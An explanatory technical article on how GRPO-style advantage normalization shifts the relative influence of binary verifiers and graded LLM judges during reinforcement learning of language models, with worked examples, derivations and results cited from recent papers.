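# How advantage normalization changes the weight of verifiers and judges in reinforcement learning of language models

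## What do verifiers, judges and advantages do in training?

Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to a language model after it has learned to predict text from a large corpus. The model writes responses to prompts, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. One training run often covers several kinds of task, such as mathematics, programming and open conversation, and different tasks need different graders. A program that checks an equation returns 0 or 1, while a language model that grades an explanation may return 0.78. The training algorithm converts each score into a second number, the advantage, before adjusting the parameters. The conversion rule determines how much each grader influences the model, even when the graders have scored equally many responses.

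### Two kinds of grader

A verifier is a program or checker that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The simplest example is in mathematics. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of open language models, describes a checker that cleans up the model's final answer, compares it with a reference answer using SymPy (a library for symbolic algebra), and returns 1 if the two agree and 0 if they do not. A response with nine correct steps and a mistake in the tenth that makes the final answer wrong gets 0, the same as a blank response.

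Many tasks have no reference answer of that sort. Mathematics and code allow deterministic checks (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026), while recent work on open-ended tasks has turned to rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model assesses one by one. A formula then combines these assessments into a single score, which depends strongly on the quality of the grading model. A judge is a language model or trained reward model that returns a graded score.

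*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the method to medical and science prompts. Each prompt has its own weighted criteria. The grading model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the weighted marks give a score between 0 and 1. For example, if a prompt asks what to do about a child's fever, the rubric might assign 0.5 to naming the warning signs that call for a doctor, 0.3 to correct advice on fluids and 0.2 to plain language. A response that meets only the first two criteria would score 0.8. Other judges don't use a rubric. For general chat, Ettinger and colleagues use Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized language model that receives the response, sometimes with a reference answer, and returns one number between 0 and 1 for overall quality.

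The literature uses these terms loosely, and both of these works also call a language model that grades responses a "verifier". When computing advantages, whether the scores are binary or graded matters more than what produces them. Ettinger and colleagues tried two ways of scoring code with test cases: one returned 1 only if the response passed every test, and the other returned the percentage of tests passed. Both are programs, but only the first is a verifier in the strict sense, because the second gives graded scores that act like a judge's in the training update.

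### From a score to a change in the model

In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy, a rule for producing responses. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) uses the usual notation, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy $\pi$ responds to a prompt $x$ with $y$. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, the word fragments that the model generates one at a time. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected score.

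An episode is one sampled response together with its score. For an agent that searches the web or runs code over many turns, the whole run is the episode. Several algorithms sample a group of responses to the same prompt. According to Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), groups often have about eight members.

The update needs one more ingredient, the gradient of the response's log-probability. This is a list of numbers, one for each parameter of the model, that gives the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that response more probable. The training program computes it for every episode, multiplies it by the episode's advantage, adds up the results and takes a step:

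$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $A_i$ for the advantage of episode $i$, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. A positive advantage makes the response more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and an advantage of zero leaves it out of the update. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the same advantage multiplies the gradient of every token, as *ARCA* (2026) explains for training with one score per response. A muddled sentence in a correct solution with a positive advantage therefore becomes more probable along with the rest.

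The score enters this formula only as a number. Bista (2026) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning* that the gradient runs through the policy's log-probabilities and never through the grader, so the grader can be a simulator, a model of human preferences or a rule with no derivative. A test suite and a language model can therefore both grade responses in one run. The update also doesn't depend on where a score came from, so if 0.8 from a judge and 1 from a verifier become the same advantage, they get the same weight in the update.

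The oldest algorithm of this family, REINFORCE (1992), multiplies the gradient by the raw score. This works on average but is noisy. If every score is positive, each update pushes up the probability of the sampled response, and the useful signal is the small difference between large pushes for good and poor responses. To reduce the noise, we can subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected score on that prompt. The result is the advantage, before any rescaling. Suppose one of four attempts at a problem is correct, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Using their mean, 0.25, as the baseline gives an advantage of 0.75 for the correct attempt and −0.25 for each of the others.

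Subtracting a baseline does not bias the update, provided that the baseline does not depend on the response it applies to. The argument is short. Averaged over the policy's own responses, a constant $b$ contributes

$$b \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

since the probabilities of all responses always sum to one. The mean of a group breaks the condition slightly, because each response's own score is part of it. The damage is small: Murphy shows that subtracting the mean of the whole group and subtracting the mean of the other members give the same advantages up to a constant factor, which is 7/8 for a group of eight.

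Three algorithms compute advantages from scores in different ways. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the expected score and uses that prediction as the baseline.

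All three also limit how far one batch of episodes can move the policy. They replace the log-probability with the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one (GRPO does this token by token), and they cut off the gradient once that ratio has moved too far in the direction of the advantage. On the first step after sampling, the ratio is 1 and the update reduces to the formula above. On later steps, the cut-off depends on the ratio and on the advantage's sign but not its size, so the advantage is still a plain multiplier.

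### Why counting episodes is not enough

The obvious way to measure a grader's influence is by how much data it scores, and developers plan their training mixtures that way. The Olmo 3 reasoning models trained on 104,869 prompts, with 30,186 in mathematics, 30,186 in precise instruction following, 23,110 in programming and 21,387 in general chat. Ettinger and colleagues aimed for roughly equal amounts per domain, with slightly more mathematics and instruction following, where training on a single dataset had seemed most effective. The judge scores only the chat prompts, so by this measure it has about a fifth of the influence.

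That figure can mislead even before advantages are considered. The Olmo 3 training program discards groups in which all scores are equal, since they have no gradient, and replaces them with other groups. A verifier produces such a group whenever the model's responses to a problem are all correct or all wrong, but a judge with a fine scale will rarely give eight responses exactly the same score. So the judge's share of the episodes that reach the update may be larger than its share of the prompts.

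A bigger problem is that episodes with small advantages contribute little to the update, which sums each episode's gradient multiplied by its advantage. An episode with an advantage of 0.01 takes up as much of the batch as one with an advantage of 1 and takes as much compute to generate, but it contributes a hundredth as much to the step if their gradients are the same size before this weighting. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, note that the common practice of mixing datasets assumes that all tasks contribute gradients of similar size. In their reinforcement learning runs, some tasks produced much larger gradients than others and biased the updates towards themselves, but those tasks did not reliably improve more.

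A better measure has to take the size of the advantages into account. Adding them up will not do, because within a group the advantages around the group's mean always sum to zero. Their squares do not cancel. Define the advantage mass of a set of episodes as the sum of their squared advantages. A grader's effective weight is its share of the batch's advantage mass, read against its share of the episodes. For grader $k$ that share of the mass is

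$$w_k = \frac{\sum_{i \in k} A_i^2}{\sum_i A_i^2}$$

where the upper sum runs over the episodes that $k$ scored and the lower one over the whole batch. Suppose two graders score eight episodes each, and the advantages from one are all 2 or −2 while those from the other are all 1 or −1. The masses are 32 and 8. The first grader has half of the episodes and 80 percent of the mass.

Squaring the advantages is natural because of how gradients add. If $g_i$ is the gradient of episode $i$, the squared length of a grader's total contribution, $\lVert \sum_i A_i g_i \rVert^2$, is the sum of the terms $A_i^2 \lVert g_i \rVert^2$ and the cross terms between different episodes. If the gradients are about equally long and point in unrelated directions, the cross terms roughly cancel, and the rest is proportional to the advantage mass. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*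 (2025) likewise describes a prompt's contribution to the update in terms of variance. For advantages with a mean of zero, the variance is the mass divided by the number of episodes.

A mass ratio is a ratio of squared lengths, so the 32 to 8 in the example corresponds to a push that is twice as long. The assumption about directions is strong, since eight answers to the same question may well resemble each other. Effective weight therefore measures what the conversion from scores to advantages does, not the actual length of the gradients or what the model learns from them.

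### Overall size and ratio

Multiplying every advantage in a batch by ten makes the step in the update formula ten times as long, exactly as a learning rate ten times as high would. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on agents that examine very large images, similarly notes that dividing all advantages in a batch by one common number changes only the length of the step and keeps the ratio between any two advantages the same. A developer who finds the steps too long or too short can correct this by adjusting only the learning rate.

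In practice, multiplying all advantages by a constant may hardly change even the length of the update. Most large training runs use Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. Adam and its relative RMSProp are scale-invariant by construction (*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), so the constant largely cancels out. One exception is when the objective has a second term, such as the penalty many runs add for drifting away from the original model. If the advantages become ten times as large, that penalty becomes ten times weaker by comparison. The Olmo 3 runs have no such penalty.

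An imbalance between graders is harder to remove, so the ratio of their advantages is the quantity to watch in a run with mixed graders. If a verifier's advantages are ten times a judge's, changing the learning rate doesn't help, because it multiplies both. Adam does not reliably help either, because it works on the summed gradient, where the two graders' contributions are already combined. It could even them out only to the extent that they move different parameters.

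### Two groups of eight

A small example batch contains two groups of eight responses. The responses in group V answer a mathematics problem, and a verifier marks four of them correct. The responses in group J answer an open question, and a judge gives each one a slightly different score.

| Group | Grader | Scores | Mean | Spread (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | verifier | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
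| J | judge | 0.70, 0.72, 0.74, 0.76, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 | 0.77 | about 0.046 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the scores in the group, or the square root of their average squared distance from the mean. Every score in group V is 0.5 from the mean, while the distances in group J range from 0.01 to 0.07.

The verifier and the judge grade the same number of answers. The judge's scores are higher on average, but subtracting each group's mean removes that difference. Group V's scores are still almost eleven times as spread out as group J's. In group V, right answers score one point higher than wrong ones, while in group J, the scores of eight answers of similar quality all fall within a range of 0.14.

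## How strongly does a 0/1 verifier push under GRPO?

GRPO removes the difference in spread between groups V and J by measuring every score in units of its own group's spread:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of response $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's $G$ scores. The formula comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model from the company DeepSeek. The report uses $G = 64$ responses per question. GRPO needs less memory and compute than PPO because it has no critic, which is typically about as large as the policy.

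DeepSeekMath introduced GRPO with a judge, a trained reward model that scored the answers. The paper argued that GRPO suits reward models because developers usually train them on comparisons between answers to the same question. Most later theory assumes a 0/1 verifier instead, because the advantage formula then becomes simple enough to work out by hand.

### What the division does to any scores

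Suppose a grader's scores all change from $r_i$ to $a r_i + b$, with $a$ positive. The mean becomes $a\mu + b$ and the spread becomes $a\sigma$, so the new advantage is

$$\frac{a r_i + b - (a\mu + b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

the same as before. A verifier that returns −1 and 1, or 0 and 100, therefore trains the model exactly as one that returns 0 and 1 does. A developer who wants the verifier to count for more can't get there by multiplying its scores.

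The advantage mass of a group is just as insensitive to the scores. The squared distances from the mean average $\sigma^2$, so they add up to $G\sigma^2$ and

$$\sum_i A_i^2 = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i (r_i - \mu)^2 = \frac{G\sigma^2}{\sigma^2} = G.$$

Every group whose scores are not all equal has a mass of $G$, so groups V and J both have a mass of 8. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives the large-group version for a verifier, in which the standardized score has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1.

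Implementations usually add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero, which lowers the mass to $G\sigma^2/(\sigma+\varepsilon)^2$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.0001, group V loses 0.04 percent of its mass, and the loss is serious only when $\sigma$ is close to $\varepsilon$. Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, as does the derivation in *SPPO* (2026). It is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{G/(G-1)}$, so a group of eight has a mass of 7 instead of 8. The ratio between two graders' masses doesn't change if their groups are the same size.

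### Right answers against wrong ones

If a verifier marks $k$ of $G$ responses correct, the mean is $k/G$ and the spread is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac{k}{G}\left(1-\tfrac{k}{G}\right)} = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Only two advantages can occur in such a group, $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ for a correct response and $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$ for a wrong one. For groups of eight they come to:

| Correct responses | σ | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Advantage mass |
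|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 8 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | – | – | 0 |

When a 0/1 verifier marks four responses correct in a group of eight, all eight advantages have the same magnitude. When it marks only one correct, that response accounts for seven eighths of the sum of squared advantages, and the seven wrong responses together account for the remaining eighth.

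Since all correct responses have one advantage and all wrong ones have another, the update splits neatly in two. Write $\bar g_+$ for the average gradient of the correct responses and $\bar g_-$ for that of the wrong ones. The group's average contribution is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i g_i = \frac{k}{G}\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}\;\bar g_+ \;-\; \frac{G-k}{G}\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}\;\bar g_- = \sigma\,(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-),$$

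because both coefficients equal $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call this the group-standard-deviation identity. It is exact for any group size and any number of parameters on the first step after sampling. Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, derive a version that keeps GRPO's cut-off on large probability ratios, and the same $\sigma$ stands in front. So GRPO divides the scores by $\sigma$, and $\sigma$ comes back as a multiplier on the update.

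### Why the mass is constant and the multiplier is not

There seems to be a contradiction here, because a group with one correct response has a multiplier of 0.33 and a group with four has a multiplier of 0.5, even though both groups have the same mass.

The explanation is that $\bar g_+ - \bar g_-$ also changes in length. With one correct response, $\bar g_+$ is the gradient of that single response, including everything peculiar to it, such as its choice of words. With four, part of what is peculiar to each one averages out. Suppose, as for effective weight, that the gradients all have the same length $L$ and point in unrelated directions. The squared length of the difference is then

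$$\frac{L^2}{k} + \frac{L^2}{G-k} = \frac{L^2 G}{k(G-k)},$$

and multiplying by $\sigma^2$ gives $L^2/G$ for every $k$. The difference grows exactly as fast as the multiplier shrinks.

Much of that length is noise, though. Take many groups from the same prompt and the peculiarities cancel, leaving only the systematic difference between right and wrong answers. Call it $\Delta$, the expected gradient of a correct response minus that of a wrong one, and let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers the prompt correctly, which is also the expected score. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, show that scores with only the mean subtracted give an update of about $p(1-p)\Delta$, and that this estimates $\nabla p$, the gradient of the expected score. GRPO has $\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\Delta$ in its place. The expected update is therefore roughly

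$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

the gradient of the expected score divided by the spread. The remaining mass is sampling noise. It moves the parameters on any one step but has no consistent direction.

The share of the mass that is signal depends on $\Delta$, which no advantage formula controls. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) arrive at the same factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in *Goldilocks RL*. They note that it doesn't determine the size of the gradient by itself, because $\Delta$ depends on the question and the model. They can prove only that the gradient's size has an upper bound proportional to this factor.

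### Extra weight for hard and easy prompts

The factor $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ weights each prompt by its difficulty. It equals 2 when the model solves a prompt half the time and about 4.6 when it solves the prompt 5 or 95 percent of the time. One percentage point of improvement from a 5 percent solve rate therefore counts about 2.3 times as much as one from a 50 percent solve rate.

Even with this weight, hard prompts don't produce the longest expected updates. If $\Delta$ were the same for every prompt, the expected update at a 5 percent pass rate would be less than half as long as at 50 percent (0.22 against 0.5). Without dividing by the standard deviation, it would be less than a fifth as long (0.0475 against 0.25), so GRPO narrows the gap.

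In the large-group limit, GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts, instead of the average success rate. The slope of this function is exactly this weight. Thrampoulidis and colleagues derive this result, as do Davis and Recht (2025) in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*. Raising a prompt's success rate from 5 to 10 percent increases the function by 0.19, while raising it from 50 to 55 percent increases it by 0.10.

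Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer this objective to the plain success rate. A model flexible enough to solve every problem would maximize both, so the choice affects the course of training but perhaps not the final result. They also say the practical effect is hard to predict when the training set has more than one question. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compared many weightings on 25,000 programming problems, using models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Concentrating on hard problems made the updates more informative but noisier.

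The figure of 4.6 also assumes a very large group. Davis and Recht prove that the expected update for a finite group is still a multiple of $\nabla p$, but with a different multiplier, and a larger $\varepsilon$ moves the objective closer to the plain success rate. Bay and Yearick calculate that the update from a group of eight is 93 percent of the large-group update at $p = 0.5$ but only 54 percent at $p = 0.05$. The weights at that group size are therefore about 1.9 and 2.5, so the hard prompt loses most of its extra weight. To get 95 percent of the large-group update, a developer would need 11 responses for the medium prompt and 69 for the hard one.

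### When the whole group agrees

Hard prompts fall short mainly because their groups so often have nothing to compare. If all responses are right or all are wrong, $\sigma$ is zero, every advantage is zero, and the group is silent. With independent responses this happens with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

If all eight responses in a group get the same reward, their advantages are all zero. The chance of this is under 1 percent at a pass rate of $p = 0.5$ and 66 percent at $p = 0.05$. It is also 66 percent at $p = 0.95$, so very easy prompts are affected as much as very hard ones.

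Bay and Yearick estimated how common this is on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 competition and textbook problems. Each problem comes with a success rate from 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model. They put these rates into the formula and averaged over the collection:

| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent groups | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

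To check this without the formula, Bay and Yearick drew groups of eight directly from the 64 recorded attempts at each problem and found that 43 percent of the groups were silent. Increasing the group size helps less and less, because 11.2 percent of the problems had either no correct attempt or no wrong one, and Bay and Yearick treat those problems as silent at every group size. This slightly overestimates the silent share, since a problem with a true success rate of 1 percent fails 64 times in a row about half the time. The percentages also apply only to one model at one point in time. For a stronger model, fewer of the problems would be impossible and more would be trivial.

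Bay and Yearick used the same data to measure the difficulty weight. They weighted each problem by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for GRPO and by $p(1-p)$ for Dr. GRPO, which is the same update without division by the standard deviation. The division raised the share of total weight on problems with success rates below 10 or above 90 percent from 13.9 to 24.7 percent, and lowered the share on problems between 40 and 60 percent from 22.8 to 17.5 percent. They call this weight gradient mass. It measures expected update length rather than squared advantages, and it assumes $\Delta$ is the same for every problem.

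These shares again describe the large-group limit. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3 to 17.0 percent. The simulation had 6,000 prompts with starting difficulties taken from Big-Math, and it represented each prompt as a single adjustable number instead of a task for a language model. After 150 steps, the prompts that started in the hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. The direction of the effect is believable, but the simulation leaves out the possibility that prompts sharing one network gain at each other's expense.

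### A verifier next to a judge that never ties

In a run with mixed graders, silent groups are what breaks the equality between them. Suppose half of the groups go to a verifier and half to a judge, all of size eight, and the judge's scale is so fine that its groups never tie. Each judge group then has a mass of 8, however close together its scores are. A verifier group has a mass of 8 if it is mixed and 0 if it is silent. If a fraction $s$ of the verifier's groups are silent, its share of the mass is

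$$\frac{1-s}{(1-s)+1}.$$

| Verifier's success probability | Silent groups | Verifier's share of the mass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 49.8% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 16.8% | 45.4% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 66.3% | 25.2% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92.3% | 7.2% |

At $p = 0.05$, the verifier grades half of the episodes but contributes a quarter of the mass. Its share would be about 36 percent if difficulties were spread as in Big-Math, where all responses get the same reward in 44 percent of groups. Larger groups bring its share closer to half. At $p = 0.05$, it is 36 percent with 16 responses per group and 49 percent with 64.

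The share also changes during training, even when the mixture is fixed. A verifier with very hard problems starts with little mass, gains some as the model begins to solve them, and loses it again when the model solves nearly all of them. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, reports evidence of this last stage in that the number of prompts the model answered correctly every time kept rising during training.

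### Discarding silent groups and refilling the batch

DAPO addresses this with dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose answers all pass or all fail and refills the batch with mixed groups. The Olmo 3 training program does the same. The rationale is that the discarded groups would shrink the batch's gradient and make it noisier. In DAPO's experiments, the run with dynamic sampling reached the same performance sooner than the run without it.

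Whether this restores the verifier's share depends on where the replacements come from. Suppose $p = 0.05$ and a batch has 100 groups, 50 for each grader. About 17 verifier groups and all 50 judge groups survive. If the program fills the 33 empty places from the same half-and-half mixture, the filter also drops about two-thirds of the new verifier groups, and the full batch ends up with about 25 verifier groups and 75 judge groups. The verifier then has a quarter of the mass, the same as without the filter. Refilling only raises the total mass from about 535 to 800, an effect a higher learning rate could also have achieved. To bring the verifier back to half, the program has to reserve 50 places for it and sample about three verifier groups for every one it keeps.

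According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), published step counts for runs with dynamic sampling usually leave out these extra samples and include only the steps on which the model learned. The number of sampling steps can be, for example, five times as high. The paper also calculates that sampling one prompt until it has produced both a right and a wrong answer takes an average of $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$ responses, or 3 at $p = 0.5$ and about 20 at $p = 0.05$. It attributes this procedure to DAPO, but DAPO's developers describe dropping the prompt and moving on to others.

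*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that the filter recovers no signal from hard prompts and tilts training towards a narrow band of medium difficulty. A hard prompt whose answers all get the same reward contributes nothing with or without the filter. Its replacement is more likely to be a medium prompt, because almost every group at $p = 0.5$ survives the filter and only a third do at $p = 0.05$. The filter therefore restores the verifier's mass but puts much of it on different problems.

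When a hard prompt does produce a mixed group, the group's mean reward overestimates the prompt's success rate. At $p = 0.05$, a mixed group of eight has at least one correct response, so its mean is at least 0.125. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that correct answers to hard prompts therefore get too little credit on average, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't fix this when $p$ is below $1/G$. In this example, a correct answer would have an advantage of 4.36 if it were calculated from the true success rate, but its advantage in a group of eight is at most 2.65.

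*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) makes a related complaint about the filter itself. On hard prompts, the filter increases the average size of the advantage much more for wrong responses than for correct ones, and the paper concludes that the model learns to avoid the errors it has sampled instead of strengthening its rare successes. The asymmetry is real, because a correct response to a hard prompt nearly always has wrong ones in its group, so the filter keeps that group, whereas most wrong responses are in silent groups, where every advantage is zero. Discarding those groups at $p = 0.05$ makes the average penalty for a wrong response about 3.3 times as large, but only because the zeros are no longer averaged in. The advantages within each remaining group are unchanged and still sum to zero, so this increase alone can't tilt the update towards punishing errors.

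A developer can also try to avoid silent groups before sampling any answers. Mahrooghi and colleagues train a small second model to predict each question's spread from its text, then mostly pick the questions with the highest predictions. On a collection of more than three million mathematics problems, five language models reached the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO in 28 to 64 percent fewer steps. This is better evidence than a simulation provides that silent groups slow the training of real models. In a mixed run, the same selection would raise the verifier's share of the mass without discarding many samples, though it too would favour problems of medium difficulty.

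## How strongly does a graded judge push under GRPO?

GRPO gives the same advantage mass to every group whose scores are not all equal, so group J has as much weight as group V, even though J's scores all lie between 0.70 and 0.84.

### Normalizing group J

GRPO subtracts group J's mean of 0.77 from each score and divides the result by the spread, about 0.0458, which is the same as multiplying by 21.8:

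| Score | Distance from mean | Advantage | Advantage squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.07 | −1.53 | 2.33 |
| 0.72 | −0.05 | −1.09 | 1.19 |
| 0.74 | −0.03 | −0.65 | 0.43 |
| 0.76 | −0.01 | −0.22 | 0.05 |
| 0.78 | +0.01 | +0.22 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | +0.03 | +0.65 | 0.43 |
| 0.82 | +0.05 | +1.09 | 1.19 |
| 0.84 | +0.07 | +1.53 | 2.33 |

The last column adds up to 8, as it does for group V, even though GRPO multiplies group V's distances from the mean by only 2. The best answer in group J gets an advantage of 1.53 for being 0.07 above its group's mean, while a correct answer in group V gets 1.00 for being 0.5 above. A gap of 0.09 on the judge's scale produces the same difference in advantage as the gap between right and wrong on the verifier's. The mass is also less evenly distributed in group J, where the top and bottom answers together account for 58 percent of it.

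Rescaling the scores leaves the advantages unchanged, so a judge that scores out of 1, 10 or 100 has the same effect. Squeezing the scores together doesn't weaken the judge either. If they ran from 0.770 to 0.784, GRPO would multiply their distances from the mean by 218 instead of 21.8 and produce the same advantages.

### How small a spread can get

When a 0/1 verifier scores a group of eight responses and the scores aren't all the same, their standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.50. GRPO divides each score's distance from the group mean by this standard deviation, which multiplies the distance by between 2 and about 3.

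A graded score has no such floor except the resolution of its scale. If the judge marks in steps of $\delta$, the smallest spread above zero occurs when all but one of the responses tie and the last one is a single step away:

$$\sigma_{\min} = \frac{\delta\sqrt{G-1}}{G}$$

If seven responses in a group of eight get the same score and the other differs by $\delta$, the standard deviation is $0.33\,\delta$. A judge that scores in hundredths can therefore produce a standard deviation of 0.0033, and dividing by it multiplies score differences by about 300. If the differing score is the higher one, that response gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, the same as when a verifier marks one response in eight correct.

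The rubric for a child's fever gives 0.5 for naming the warning signs, 0.3 for correct advice on fluids and 0.2 for plain language, so unequal scores differ by at least 0.1. Suppose seven answers name the warning signs in plain language and score 0.7, while the eighth names them and adds correct advice on fluids but is full of jargon, and scores 0.8. The eighth answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a response that solves a mathematics problem on which the other seven fail.

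Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove this contrast for scores that are vote shares in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*. With groups of eight and 0/1 scores, the multipliers of any two groups that contain both scores differ by a factor of at most 1.51. When each score is the share of $n$ people who agree with a response, GRPO can magnify a single vote $n$-fold. For example, with 40 voters, a response with one vote gets the same advantage as a response with all 40 in another group, if the other responses in both groups have none.

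The 1.51 figure applies only to groups of eight. The general bound in their proof is $G/(2\sqrt{G-1})$, which gives 2.07 for groups of 16 and 4.03 for the groups of 64 in DeepSeekMath. A 0/1 verifier's multiplier therefore varies more in large groups, but still far less than the multiplier of a judge with a fine scale.

### Fractions of human votes

Li and colleagues tested fractional scores on film recommendations. They trained the model on Reddit requests, each with film suggestions from one or more people. For each request, the model writes eight lists of 20 titles, and GRPO compares the lists position by position. An earlier method, Rank-GRPO, randomly picks one of the people who replied and gives a title 1 if that person named it. Li and colleagues compared this with two scores that use all the replies. One is the fraction of people who named the title, and the other, ReMaRk, is 1 if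 anyone named it. The fractions come from human votes, so these runs show how GRPO handles fractional scores but not how it handles a language model's grading errors.

A Llama-3.2-3B run that used the fractional score and GRPO's per-group division diverged after about 850 steps. Its KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting model, rose from 0.6 to 47, and its responses grew from 150 to more than 400 tokens. A run with the same division but 0/1 scores from one person stayed stable. A run that kept the fractional scores but divided by a spread computed over the whole batch kept improving past that point, although its KL divergence sometimes jumped as high as 10.6. This comparison suggests that the first run diverged because it combined fractional scores with per-group division.

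Later runs with the same combination did not fail in this way. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B three times with added rewards and penalties that kept the lists near 20 titles. Two runs stayed stable, and the third had a KL divergence of 392 in one ten-step window before returning to about 0.4. That spike is weak evidence against fractional scores, because a larger model trained on the 0/1 ReMaRk score also had spikes, up to 263. On test requests, the fractional score and ReMaRk led to similar recall, the percentage of people's titles that appear in the model's list. The difference was −0.08 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.45 to 0.29. Li and colleagues conclude that the $n$-fold magnification is a worst case, not the typical outcome. Both the model and the length control had changed, so the runs don't show which of them prevented the divergence.

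Another comparison comes closer to testing the magnification. Li and colleagues averaged the score over one, two, four or all of the people who replied. Averaging over more people makes the scale finer. With one fixed divisor for all groups, validation recall rose from 23.5 to 24.0, 24.7 and 24.9. With GRPO's division, it rose from 24.0 to 24.3 and 24.7, then fell to 23.7 when the average covered everyone. They think the finer scale probably caused the drop. These runs drew requests in proportion to their number of replies, so the requests with the finest fractions came up most often. The runs that were level with ReMaRk drew all requests equally often.

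### When the differences are mostly error

A small difference between two scores may be a real difference in quality, or the judge may simply have scored one answer a little too high. Write the score as $r_i = q_i + e_i$, where $q_i$ is the true quality of response $i$ on the judge's scale and $e_i$ is the judge's error. GRPO divides both parts by the same spread:

$$A_i = \frac{q_i - \bar q}{\sigma} + \frac{e_i - \bar e}{\sigma}$$

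If quality within the group has variance $\tau^2$ and the judge's errors are independent with variance $s^2$, then $\sigma^2$ is roughly $\tau^2 + s^2$. Error then accounts for about $s^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$ of the group's advantage mass, which totals $G$ regardless of this share. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.03, they would account for 2 percent of the mass in a group with a spread of 0.2 and 43 percent in group J, or all of it if all eight answers were equally good.

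Verifiers make mistakes too, and a wrong answer that passes by accident in a group of failures gets an advantage of +2.65. But when all eight answers are equally wrong, an accurate verifier gives them the same score, so every advantage is zero. A judge with a fine scale and even a slight error almost never gives them the same score, and normalization turns the small differences into a full-sized update based only on the judge's error.

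Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, make the same split for judges that rate travel plans for several people with conflicting wishes. They take a response whose true quality is one standard deviation from its group's mean and calculate how often its advantage has the correct sign. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the probability is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau/s}{\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right),$$

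where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For groups of eight this gives:

| True spread divided by error (τ/s) | Error's share of the mass | Chance of the correct sign | Advantage mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 98% | 8 |
| 1 | 50% | 86% | 8 |
| 1/2 | 80% | 70% | 8 |
| 1/3 | 90% | 64% | 8 |

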